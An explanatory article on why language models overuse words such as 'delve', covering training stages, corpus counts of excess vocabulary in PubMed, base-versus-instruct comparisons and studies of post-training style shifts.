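# How Human Feedback Training Leads Language Models to Overuse Certain Words

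## Overused words and the training that may cause them

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on very large collections of human writing to produce text piece by piece. These models use some words far more often than people do, and "delve" is the best-known example. For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts from short summaries of real ones. "Delves" appeared about 183 times per million words in the generated abstracts, compared with 0.3 times per million in PubMed, the public database of biomedical abstracts.

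That gap is odd, because a model that has learned to predict human text should use a word about as often as it appears in that text. One possible cause is a late stage of training in which people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. If those people even slightly prefer answers with certain words, training could make the model overuse those words. This explanation is plausible and has been partly tested, but there are several others.

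### Overused compared with what?

A word or phrase is overused if a model produces it clearly more often than it appears in a stated baseline, usually human text of the same kind. The common unit of frequency is occurrences per million words (opm). Stating the baseline matters because a word can be overused relative to one baseline but not another.

Whether ChatGPT-3.5 overuses "boasts" depends on the human text used for comparison. Juzek and Ward counted 5.4 opm in the model's abstracts and 0.16 in PubMed, a more than thirtyfold difference within the same genre. No collection contains all human text, and the large general collections that can stand in for it differ. The word appears at 1.5 opm in Wikipedia, which is still below the model's rate, but at 14.1 opm in a Leipzig collection of mostly news text, which is well above it. These counts can all be correct, since journalists presumably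 have more reason than biomedical authors to use the word, for example when describing a town's museums.

The best way to test whether a model merely repeats its training data would be to compare its output with that data. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so Juzek and Ward had to use the public collections as a proxy.

Researchers can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself. A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text. An instruct model is the same model after further training to answer requests. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, gave both versions of six models the first halves of PubMed abstracts and let them write the rest. They then checked which words appeared in a 50-word stretch of each continuation, using the real second halves as the human reference.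 "Suggest" appeared in 9.3 percentage points more of the instruct models' stretches than of the human ones. But the base models were already 9.6 points above the human level, so the overuse began before people compared the models' answers. For "furthermore", the instruct models were 7.7 points above the human level, and nearly all of that gap arose after the base model stage.

Studies that mix several kinds of text need to take particular care with genre. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, found that GPT-4o overused words such as "tapestry" and "palpable" across academic prose, news, fiction, blogs and scripts. Most of these words would be unremarkable in a novel but stand out in a newspaper or journal article, so they seem odd partly because of where the model uses them.

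Overuse also differs from misuse. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) use "verbal tic" only for a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the passage needs. They warn that a raw count cannot identify one, since technical terms, for instance, have to recur. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference between needed and unneeded uses of a Mandarin construction that means "not X, but Y". For example, "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful if the user has just reported that a faster processor did not help, but it rejects an idea no one held if nobody has mentioned the processor.

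Peng and colleagues found between 2.5 and 9.2 times as many cases in the answers of five commercial models as in the same length of human writing. They classified 307 of the models' cases and found that about 1% were wrong and 53% were correct but unneeded. A third of the human cases were also unneeded, though that sample had only 33 cases. Comparing counts against a baseline can therefore show that a model overuses an expression, but not that any particular use is bad.

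### The stages of training

Developers train a chat model in stages, and the stages differ in what they ask the model to match.

The first stage is next-token prediction, also called pretraining. A token is a word or a piece of one. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT’s goblin problem* reproduces OpenAI's example, a sentence with a gap at the end: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. If "delves" follows "This study" once in 5,000 cases, the best probability to give it there is one in 5,000. Sampling words at those probabilities will produce "delves" at roughly the human rate. This is the reason to expect a model to use words as people do, and it applies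 to the base model, which this stage produces.

A base model makes a poor assistant because it continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. So developers add post-training, which covers all training after next-token prediction on the large text collection. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers that people or other models wrote. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but it trains on different text and much less of it, so it can pick up the vocabulary of whoever wrote the examples.

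Preference training comes next. Raters, the people who judge model answers for training, typically see two answers to one request and mark the better one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this method is used because human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, and choosing between two outputs handles the inconsistency better than scoring does. The resulting pairs, each with the preferred answer marked, make up the preference data.

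Prediction and SFT both train the model to match text in which each word appears at some definite rate. A preference label records only which of two answers was preferred. It doesn't indicate how often "delves" should appear in a thousand abstracts, so if the word helps an answer win, the label itself sets no limit on its use.

### What training does with a rated pair

Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of this kind in an experiment that imitated the raters' task. In one pair, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote both abstracts for the same paper on spinal cord injury. One opens "This study delves into the impacts of maintaining mean arterial blood pressure", and the other opens "This study explores the impact of maintaining mean arterial blood pressure". Suppose a rater marks the "delves" version as better.

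Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that mark in two steps. The developers first train a reward model, a model that takes a request with one answer and returns a score. Training adjusts it until the "delves" abstract tends to score higher than the "explores" abstract, and likewise for the other pairs. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A term called the KL penalty discourages the language model from moving its probabilities too far from their starting values. The reward model replaces human raters for most of these new answers, which makes the method affordable, but any error in its estimate of their preferences carries over into the language model's training.

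Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pair, making the preferred abstract more probable relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. Both abstracts begin with "This study" and first differ at the third word, where DPO makes "delves" more probable relative to "explores". In DPO's basic form, the model generates no new answers during training, so the method depends entirely on the pairs that the developers collected beforehand.

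Neither method has information about why the rater chose one abstract over the other. The two abstracts differ in more than a verb. In the "delves" version, the findings "surpass previous knowledge", while the other version names the target blood pressure in its first sentence. The supposedly plain version even contains "crucial", which Juzek and colleagues later found among the words that instruct models overuse. No method could determine from one pair which of these differences mattered. Over many thousands of pairs, training can favor a word if the answers that contain it win more often than they lose, even if the word never caused a win and only appeared in answers that were better for other reasons.

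Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting more data from the trained model and using it to improve the reward model, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes.

People no longer supply all of the feedback. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model does the rating. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) associates RLHF with OpenAI and RLAIF with Anthropic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers RLAIF alongside Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles. With written rubrics like these, people write the instructions instead of comparing individual answers. A preference for certain words could then come from the judging model, which may have acquired it in its own training.

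### A chain of four links

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose that raters have a preference for certain words so slight that it has hidden its own effect, and that training at scale entrenches it. Spelled out, the hypothesis needs four things to be true:

1. **Raters prefer texts with certain words.** They need not know it. Juzek and Ward suspect that people who skim unfamiliar text in a hurry take some words as a sign of quality.
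2. **The reward model learns the preference.** It has only the texts and the choices to go on, so a word that predicts winning is useful to it. Where developers use DPO, as Meta did for Llama 3, the language model takes up the preference directly.
3. **Optimisation enlarges it.** A small advantage in score, applied in the same direction over a long training run, makes a large difference to how often the word appears.
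4. **The habit spreads beyond the rated cases.** Juzek and Ward doubt that raters saw many scientific abstracts, so a taste formed on other academic prose would have to carry over.

OpenAI has described such spreading in its own models. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the company traced a surge in mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers to a reward that it had applied only to an optional "nerdy" personality. Because the reward was for a personality, the case supports the link from reward to overuse but doesn't show whether ordinary raters like goblins.

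Raters' preference for a word may not make the model use it more. If the preference is weak and raters' choices are noisy, the reward model may not learn it. Even if it does, a strong KL penalty may keep the word's frequency near its starting level. Evidence that people prefer texts with "intricate" would therefore not be enough to explain why a model writes it so often, and the model's frequent use of the word is weak evidence of what people prefer.

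The reasoning is more indirect for whole constructions than for words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the overuse of emphatic self-correction, such as "not X, but Y", mainly to how developers train models. It acknowledges that its case against preference training extrapolates from Juzek and Ward's work on single words, and that its own counts cannot establish the cause because they include no base model.

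### Rival explanations

Juzek and Ward discuss most of the alternative explanations in their 2024 paper, where they treat them as possible additions to the feedback explanation as much as replacements for it.

- **Pretraining data.** The words may be common in some part of what the model read, such as a particular variety of English, so that the model is reproducing a human rate after all.
- **SFT examples.** The example answers may be full of the words, especially if another model with the same habit wrote them.
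- **Architecture.** Something in the design of the network may favour some words over others, or the left-to-right production of text may leave phrases standing that a human writer would delete on revision.
- **Decoding settings.** These are the rules for picking a token from the model's probabilities, and a rule that always takes the most probable one can turn a narrow lead into a constant choice.
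- **The genre that the prompt asks for.** A request for a scientific abstract may call up a register, the variety of a language used for one kind of occasion, that the model associates with "delve" and "intricate" more strongly than scientists do.

Decoding, the way words are picked from a model's probabilities, can greatly affect style. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, GPT-3.5-turbo, used for plain text completion, came very close to human style on one measure at a temperature of 1, which samples words according to the model's own probabilities. At a temperature of 0, which always picks the most probable word, the same model ranked second to last. Juzek and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for all their continuations, so some of what they measured in the base models, including the result for "suggest", may come from always picking the most probable word.

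Comparing base and instruct models under identical settings rules out architecture and pretraining data as causes of any difference in word use, because the two versions share both. The comparison cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training, since developers usually apply both to turn the base model into the instruct model.

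## Which words models overuse and how they are counted

Researchers identify overused words by counting, either in writing published before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or in text they had models produce. They count because readers' impressions are unreliable. People notice "delve" because it is rare in ordinary prose, but they may miss a common word that a model uses slightly too often in every answer.

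### The 21 words from PubMed

For their 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward collected the abstracts in PubMed up to early May 2024, about 26.7 million abstracts with more than 5.2 billion words. They compared each word's frequency in 2020, before language models were in wide use, with its frequency in 2024. About 7,300 words showed a statistically significant increase in a chi-square test.

Many of these rises, such as that of "metaverse", had an obvious cause other than chatbots. "Omicron" spiked because a coronavirus variant received that name. The two authors independently reviewed the words with the largest percentage rises and removed those that scientific advances or world events could explain. They kept any word they disagreed about, and stopped once they had 50 words with no evident cause.

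An unexplained rise in a word's use need not come from a model, though. "Mash" became ten times as common, but ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. So Juzek and Ward also identified the words ChatGPT overuses, by comparing their ChatGPT-3.5 abstracts with human ones. They had the model summarize randomly chosen abstracts from 2020, then write new abstracts from its summaries. This imitated what they believed was common practice when ChatGPT could not accept a whole paper. Each generated abstract had the same subject as a human one, so differences in topic could not explain differences in vocabulary.

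Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more frequent in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the human ones. These 21 are forms of 14 base words, because Juzek and Ward counted forms such as "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" separately. The table gives their frequencies in opm. The last column shows the results of repeating the test with GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, using the same summaries.

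| Word | PubMed 2020 | PubMed 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 183.17 | 23.01 |
| delved | 0.12 | 2.90 | 6.71 | 0.61 |
| delving | 0.12 | 2.38 | 8.72 | 0.61 |
| showcasing | 0.59 | 8.79 | 30.19 | 58.14 |
| delve | 0.58 | 8.50 | 19.46 | 18.17 |
| boasts | 0.11 | 1.15 | 5.37 | 0.61 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 60.39 | 1,048.94 |
| comprehending | 0.56 | 5.58 | 6.71 | 7.27 |
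| intricacies | 0.60 | 5.22 | 15.43 | 27.25 |
| surpassing | 1.37 | 10.50 | 5.37 | 17.56 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 163.04 | 316.14 |
| underscoring | 2.70 | 17.17 | 10.06 | 313.71 |
| garnered | 2.44 | 13.13 | 20.80 | 173.21 |
| showcases | 0.82 | 4.31 | 28.85 | 4.24 |
| emphasizing | 8.30 | 41.27 | 138.21 | 367.61 |
| underscore | 7.42 | 36.40 | 18.12 | 1,365.08 |
| realm | 2.25 | 10.85 | 10.74 | 54.51 |
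| surpasses | 0.85 | 3.96 | 4.03 | 4.24 |
| groundbreaking | 0.87 | 3.75 | 38.92 | 17.56 |
| advancements | 12.49 | 47.17 | 319.37 | 407.59 |
| aligns | 1.55 | 5.68 | 6.71 | 19.99 |

The table ranks words by percentage change, which puts "delves" first. Its frequency rose about 68-fold, from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words (opm), while "underscores" rose about tenfold, from 4.50 to 45.19 opm. In absolute terms, "underscores" gained more, at 40.7 opm compared with 14.2 for "delves". PubMed abstracts average a little under 200 words, so a million words is roughly 5,000 abstracts. In 2020, "delves" appeared about once per 24,000 abstracts and "underscores" about once per 1,100. By 2024, "delves" appeared about once per 350 abstracts and "underscores" about once per 110.

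Juzek and Ward chose their candidates by percentage increase, so their list leans towards words that used to be rare. The 21 words combined gained about 278 occurrences per million (opm). A common word that rose from 500 to 800 opm would have gained more than that, but its 60% increase would have been far below the smallest on the list, 267% for "aligns".

Human authors were already using almost all of the 21 words more often before ChatGPT existed, so a comparison of 2020 with 2024 includes that earlier growth in the spike. Juzek and Ward conclude that models may be accelerating a change already under way.

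### Excess vocabulary

When a word was already becoming more common, researchers can project its earlier trend forward and count only the use above that projection. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues did this for 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025). They took the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare the deaths in a pandemic with the number predicted from earlier years.

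They recorded only whether an abstract contained a word, so five uses in one abstract counted once. For each of 26,657 words, they drew a straight line through the shares of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022 and extended the line to 2024. They left out 2023 because models might already have affected it. The excess gap is the actual 2024 share minus the projected share, and the excess ratio is the actual share divided by the projected share.

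The two measures pick out different words. A word that goes from 0.1% of abstracts to 1% has a ratio of 10 but a gap of under one percentage point, while a word that goes from 50% to 60% has a ratio of only 1.2 but a gap of ten points. Kobak and colleagues found much the same words as Juzek and Ward when they ranked by ratio, with "delves" at 28 times its expected share and "underscores" at 13.8. The words with the largest gaps were "potential" at 5.2 percentage points, "findings" at 4.1 and "crucial" at 3.7. None of these is among the 21 words, and few readers would take "findings" in an abstract as a sign of a chatbot.

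Vocabulary changes every year, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same calculation on earlier years. "Ebola" reached a ratio of 9.9 in 2015 and "zika" 40.4 in 2017, but from 2013 to 2019 no word had a gap above one percentage point. There were up to 190 excess words a year during the pandemic and 454 in 2024. The pandemic words were nearly all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". Of the 454 words in 2024, 379 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A new disease can explain why authors write "remdesivir", but it is hard to think of an event other than the arrival of chatbots that would make authors across biomedicine write "notably" more often within two years.

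### From word counts to model use

Kobak and colleagues used these gaps to estimate the share of abstracts that had been processed with a model. If 5.2 percentage points more abstracts contain "potential" than the trend predicts, and models caused the excess, then at least 5.2% of all abstracts were processed with a model. The estimate rises when they count abstracts that contain any word from a set. A set of 291 rarer style words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "additionally", "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They averaged the two to estimate that at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024 were processed with a model, or more than 200,000 papers a year.

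The true share is probably much higher. The gap misses abstracts that a model edited without adding any of the chosen words, and it also misses those that would have contained such a word anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, show how to correct for part of this. Let $b$ be the share of abstracts that a model worked on, $h$ the share of purely human abstracts that contain a given word, and $m$ the share of model-assisted ones that do. The share observed in the whole collection is then

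$$o = (1-b)\,h + b\,m, \quad\text{so}\quad b = \frac{o-h}{m-h}.$$

Nobody can observe $m$ directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so $b$ is at least $(o-h)/(1-h)$. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained "these", and the earlier trend predicted 33%. Dividing the 17-point gap by 0.67 shows that a model worked on at least 25% of the abstracts.

Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for sets of words so large that almost every model-assisted text should contain at least one of them, which brings $m$ close to 1 and the lower bound close to the real share. In open-access papers from PubMed Central, they estimated that 31% of abstracts were model-assisted in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers, the December estimate was 89%, though this counts a paper even if a model edited only part of it.

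They also tested the method on simulated texts, where its estimates were always within two percentage points of the true share. In the simulation they knew how often human authors used each word, but for real papers they had to extend a trend from 2018–2022 up to three years ahead, and human habits may have shifted in that time. Some authors may have started to copy the models' words, while others may have avoided them so that their writing wouldn't look like a chatbot's. Holzwarth and colleagues do not know which effect is larger, but they expect both to be small compared with direct editing. A mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley supports this expectation, with over 70% of respondents reporting that they used models for writing assistance.

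### Why these counts cannot explain the vocabulary

How often a word appears in published abstracts depends partly on how many authors use a model, which model they use, what they ask it to do and what they delete afterwards. A count of the published text does not separate these factors from the model's own tendency to overuse certain words.

Juzek and Ward's numbers show how hard it is to separate them. Suppose ChatGPT-3.5 wrote all the model-written abstracts in 2024, using Juzek and Ward's prompts. By the formula above, with word frequencies in place of shares of abstracts, the model would need to have written 8% of all abstracts to explain the rise of "delves" and 73% to explain the rise of "underscores". For GPT-4o-mini, the figures would be 62% and 4%. No share of ChatGPT-3.5 abstracts could explain the rise of "underscore", because the word's frequency was 36 opm in PubMed but only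 18 opm in that model's output. Researchers were presumably using several models by then, with their own prompts. Published estimates that rely on generated text have the same problem. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two such studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 estimated the share of model use at 35% and 18%.

Kobak and colleagues avoid the problem by using no generated text, but they acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish authors who used a model from authors who picked up its words by reading. It may also miss people who used a model and then edited out its typical words. The gap was about 5 points for papers from the United Kingdom and about 20 for papers from China, and part of that difference could be because native speakers are better at noticing and removing those words.

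The corpus studies give good evidence that scientists use models and that the models have distinctive vocabularies, but even a perfect estimate of model use would not show where those vocabularies come from. "Delves" would have spread through PubMed in the same way whether ChatGPT got the word from its pretraining text, from example answers or from raters. To find the source, researchers have to examine the models, for instance by comparing base and instruct versions, or run experiments with raters.

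### How the words have changed

The set of overused words changes between models. In Juzek and Ward's test, "delves" fell from 183 opm with ChatGPT-3.5 to 23 with GPT-4o-mini, and "boasts" was no longer overused. "Underscore" rose from 18 opm to 1,365, which is more than one occurrence for every four abstracts. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o-mini wrote from summaries by the older model and was told to act as a world-leading scientist, though using GPT-4o and a plainer instruction in a smaller check made no noticeable difference. Juzek and Ward could not tell whether the cause was intervention by OpenAI, raters growing tired of "delve", or something else.

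Prospect's *Only chatbots use em dashes—or do they?* (May 2025) lists "delve", "crucial", "tapestry", "testament" and "leverage" among the words typical of chatbots and treats the em dash as the best-known sign of their writing. Much of that description was out of date a year later.

In July 2026 The Economist published a comparison of its own articles with versions written by the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *How to spot AI writing*. The models worked from short summaries without web access, and the whole collection came to 1.2 million words. To avoid mistaking the magazine's house style for human writing in general, the journalists also compared the models' texts with articles from three American news outlets and excerpts from novels.

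"Delve" had disappeared and "tapestry" had become less common. The models now overused blander words such as "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences", and the most overused word was "and". Only Claude still used more em dashes than human writers, while ChatGPT used markedly fewer. Both used "not X but Y" and "not only X but also Y" more often than people did. A model had also written the summaries, so some of the vocabulary could have come from the prompt, a weakness shared by Juzek and Ward's abstracts.

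More detailed counts come from Graphite, a marketing firm with a commercial interest in the subject because it sells search-engine optimization. For Graphite's *AI Tells*, Druck and colleagues (2026) collected about 10,000 human articles and had nine models write on the same topics. The human articles all predate ChatGPT, according to Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains*, so no chatbot can have influenced them. Druck and colleagues searched for words, short phrases and patterns that a model used at least twice as often as the human writers. They found nearly 13,000 across the nine models, and 65% of these were overused by only one developer's models.

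The best-known chatbot words have also become less common in these counts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used a group of them, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than the human writers did, and it used em dashes 88% less often. Claude Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as the human writers. The Economist got a different result for Claude, perhaps because it used different human texts or tested different versions of Claude. Clubic reports that the em dash rate fell from 2.92 per thousand words in Claude Opus 5 to 0.015 in its successor, Claude Opus 5.5.

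Contrast constructions have lasted better. Druck and colleagues grouped expressions such as "rather than" and "not just", and found that Astra used them 12 times as often as the human writers. Claude Opus 5 made comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often. Opus 5.5 uses "not X but Y" much less than earlier versions, but it now tends to write that something is "more than X", according to *Эти слова выдают ИИ*, a report on the study by the Ukrainian outlet TSN. The newer phrase still contrasts something with a lesser idea.

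Much of the other overused vocabulary changes between versions. Druck and colleagues found about 3,700 overused expressions in Astra, slightly more than in GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Only 45% of the expressions overused by either model were overused by both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Among Anthropic's models, the total fell from 3,746 in Claude Opus 4 to 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 newly overuses some expressions, such as "this matters", which it writes 116 times as often as people do.

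These multiples need the same caution as the percentage rise of "delves", because a phrase that people hardly ever write can reach 116 times the human rate and still be uncommon. The totals also depend on where Graphite set its threshold. The Jensen-Shannon divergence covers the whole vocabulary and is zero if two collections use every word equally often. Clubic reports that it fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, so Claude's word use moved closer to the human articles. It rose from 0.101 for Sol to 0.109 for Astra, so a model can drop the words people complain about and still move further from human vocabulary overall.

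The general design of language models presumably changes little between neighbouring versions, so it can't easily explain such quick turnover. Changes in any training stage could explain it, as could instructions that developers add afterwards. Wu and colleagues point out that there are still few comparable measurements of the newest models, so Graphite's numbers for each version have had little independent checking.

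Published text reflects all this after a delay. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, an American research organization, Chavda and colleagues (2026) ran nearly half a million English-language webpages through an AI-writing detector. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. InfoCom's *Pew* (2026) reports a share of 35% among pages with a detectable date after ChatGPT's release, though those pages are a small, non-random part of the web.

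Pew also counted individual writing habits in pages from after the release. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026) reports that em dashes rose from 5.79 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.19 in early 2026. Words like "delve", "interplay" and "testament" more than doubled, and "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, though it remains rare. Em dashes were therefore still becoming more common on the web until a few months before the release of Astra and Opus 5.5, which hardly use them. Pages written by older models stay online, and a growing share of new pages involves some model, so "delve" can become more common on the web even after the newest models have stopped overusing it.

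## At which stage of training the overuse appears

A model can start overusing a word at any stage of training. Developers rarely publish a version from every stage, so most of the evidence comes from comparing a base model with its instruct model. If only the instruct model overuses a word, the overuse probably began during post-training.

Base and instruct models are hard to compare fairly. If researchers give both models raw text to continue, they take the instruct model outside its normal use. If they instead write a suitable prompt for each model, the prompts may cause part of the difference in word use. Base models also tend to repeat themselves or wander off topic, so researchers often clean the output, which can change the word counts.

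### Two tests on Llama models

Juzek and Ward avoided these problems in their 2024 paper by comparing two models without having either write anything. The models were Meta's Llama 2-Base and Llama 2-Chat, which is the same model after fine-tuning and RLHF. They gave both models 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT-3.5's versions of them, then calculated each model's per-word entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words. They interpreted higher entropy as greater surprise.

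Llama 2-Base had nearly the same entropy on human abstracts (1.616) as on ChatGPT's (1.633). Llama 2-Chat had lower entropy on both, but the drop was larger on ChatGPT's abstracts (to 0.886) than on the human ones (to 1.051). After post-training, Llama 2 therefore made more confident predictions on text from another company's chatbot than on human text. The two versions share an architecture, so Juzek and Ward concluded that fine-tuning and RLHF were more likely than architecture to have caused the overuse.

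The result is suggestive at best. ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in much more than their use of the 21 words, as Juzek and Ward acknowledge, and the gap could come from sentence structure or the order in which an abstract presents its findings. Entropy also measures only how certain a model's predictions are, and that certainty can be high even when the predicted word is wrong.

In their 2025 paper, Juzek and Ward split each of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had the base and instruct versions of a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, continue the first halves. GPT-4o then removed repetition and comments such as "Certainly, here is ..." from the continuations, leaving 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from the instruct model. Juzek and Ward counted forms of the same word together, such as "delve" and "delves", and compared each word's frequency in the two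 models' text.

"Nuanced" rose the most, by 8,342%, from 0.6 opm in the base model's text to 51.4 in the instruct model's. That percentage is unreliable because 0.6 opm in 2.3 million words is about one occurrence. If the base model had happened to write "nuanced" three times, the increase would have been about 2,700%. The instruct model used the word around a hundred times, so the rise itself is not in doubt, but the ranking by percentage depends heavily on a handful of chance occurrences in the base model's text. "Underscore" ranks only sixth, but its increase is better supported, with about ten occurrences in the base text and more than 200 in the instruct text.

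The top 20 also include "radar" and "theanine", a compound in tea. "Theanine" probably made the list because one or two of the abstracts were about it and the instruct model kept repeating the word, not because raters liked it. A chi-square test treats every occurrence as independent, so a single repetitive continuation can make a word look generally overused. Juzek and Ward accept that a few such words got onto the list. Counting the continuations that contain a word instead of its total occurrences, as Kobak and colleagues did with abstracts, would have removed most of them.

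The cleaning is a smaller concern. GPT-4o also overuses certain words, and it may have added some of them while cleaning the texts. But it cleaned both sets, so any words it added should appear in both and make the difference look smaller, unless it rewrote one set much more heavily than the other.

Juzek and Ward also compared the instruct model's text with the real second halves of the abstracts. Of the 814 words that the instruct model used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also significantly more frequent than in the human text. The increases were therefore almost never corrections that brought a word the base model underused up to its human rate.

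The 813 words do not measure how much of the overuse comes from post-training, though, because the procedure starts from words that rose between the two versions and so leaves out any word that both overuse equally. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez found one such word, "suggest", which their six base models already used far more often than people did.

Llama's instruct version differs from its base version in several ways, including instruction tuning, training to use software tools, and safety training. Juzek and Ward attribute the new vocabulary mainly to human feedback because none of the other differences is known to cause word overuse. This argument rests on a lack of evidence, and the stage-by-stage results below make it look weaker than it did in 2025.

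### Changes in style beyond single words

Post-training changes much more than how often a model uses certain words. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of 500 human texts, 100 each from college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces. It compared the human continuation of each opening with one from a base model and one from its instruct version, keeping only model continuations within 20% of the human one's length.

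The researchers first measured how much of each continuation also occurs in older text. For every word, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a collection of roughly 600 billion tokens, nearly all from before 2023. The overlap is the average length of these runs. For scientific abstracts, it was 12.2 words in the human continuations, 8.8 in the base models' and 6.3 in the instruct models'. The order was the same in all five genres, although the averages for opinion pieces were close together, at 6.1, 5.1 and 4.8.

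The human scores are probably too high to be a fair target, because the collection includes some of the sources the human texts came from. The comparison between base and instruct models is more useful, but a base model that reproduces a memorized article will also score well, so high overlap doesn't always mean natural writing.

Anand and colleagues then ran the texts through programs that detect AI writing. Pangram, the most accurate in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the instruct models' continuations and only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag the instruct models more often, and it also wrongly flagged more human text. These results suggest that what detectors recognize as "AI writing" is largely a product of post-training. They don't prove that base models write like people, because detectors presumably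 learn mainly from chatbot output, which is what their customers want to catch.

Part of the gap came from the prompts. The base models received the raw opening, while the instruct models received a request to write a text, such as a news article, with that opening. When Anand and colleagues gave three instruct models the same raw text as their base versions, the instruct models' detection rates were still higher, by 31 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 51 for Llama 3.1-8B and 90 for Gemma-2-9B.

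#### An internal direction for the style

The same researchers looked for this change inside the models. At each layer of its network, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or vector. Anand and colleagues averaged these vectors over the words that each version generated for 25 openings, and subtracted the base model's average from the instruct model's. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction $v$ along which post-training has shifted the model. They then removed that direction from the instruct model as it wrote, by replacing each internal vector $x$ with

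$$x' = x - \alpha\,(x \cdot v)\,v.$$

The term $x \cdot v$ measures how far $x$ points along $v$, and with $\alpha = 1$ the subtraction completely removes the component of $x$ along $v$. Each layer gives its own candidate for $v$. The researchers chose the one that lowered Pangram's detection rate most on the 25 openings and tested it on 500 others.

Removing the chosen direction lowered Pangram's detection rate by at least 73 percentage points in seven of eleven models. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate fell from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions from four of the models lowered it by at most 1.6 points, so the large drops depend on which direction is removed. Detectors not used to choose the direction also mostly flagged the altered texts less often.

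The altered models wrote more plainly, with fewer rhetorical flourishes and less formatting, but also somewhat worse. A judging model rated their texts about three quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale, both for fluency and for relevance to the request. One essay on Chinese values contained phrases like "that's change". The direction therefore affects some of the model's competence as well as its style, and clumsier writing may explain part of the lower detection rate.

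The method worked only partly or hardly at all on four of the models. The detection rate fell by 36 points for Mistral-7B, by 10 for the smallest Qwen model, and by 6 each for Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B. After the removal, Pangram still flagged about nine in ten texts or more from the last two. Their style is as recognizable as the other models', but no single direction accounts for it. Anand and colleagues suggest that this depends on the model family and how its developers post-trained it.

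#### Grammar and register

None of these measurements counts individual words, but studies of grammar give some idea of how words and style are connected. Reinhart and colleagues had models continue 500-word passages of human text for another 500 words, then compared 66 features of the results with human writing. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the instruct models used present participial clauses (as in "The treatment reduced pain, *underscoring its value*") two to five times as often as people did. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation"). The Llama base models came closer to human writing.

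Several of the 21 overused words from PubMed are verbs that fit this kind of clause, including "underscoring", "showcasing" and "emphasizing". Models may therefore overuse some words because they overuse a construction. Raters may have liked sentences that end with why a result matters, rather than the word "underscoring" itself, and a model that writes many such sentences would use these verbs often.

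*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compares whole registers, using groups of grammatical features that tend to occur together in a given kind of writing. The base version of Llama 3.1 matched human English best overall. OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 also did very well, especially on a group of features where most other models failed. The instruct version of GPT-3.5 did badly on some texts, and its results for them clustered at nearly the same values, as if it had written them all in one register regardless of the original.

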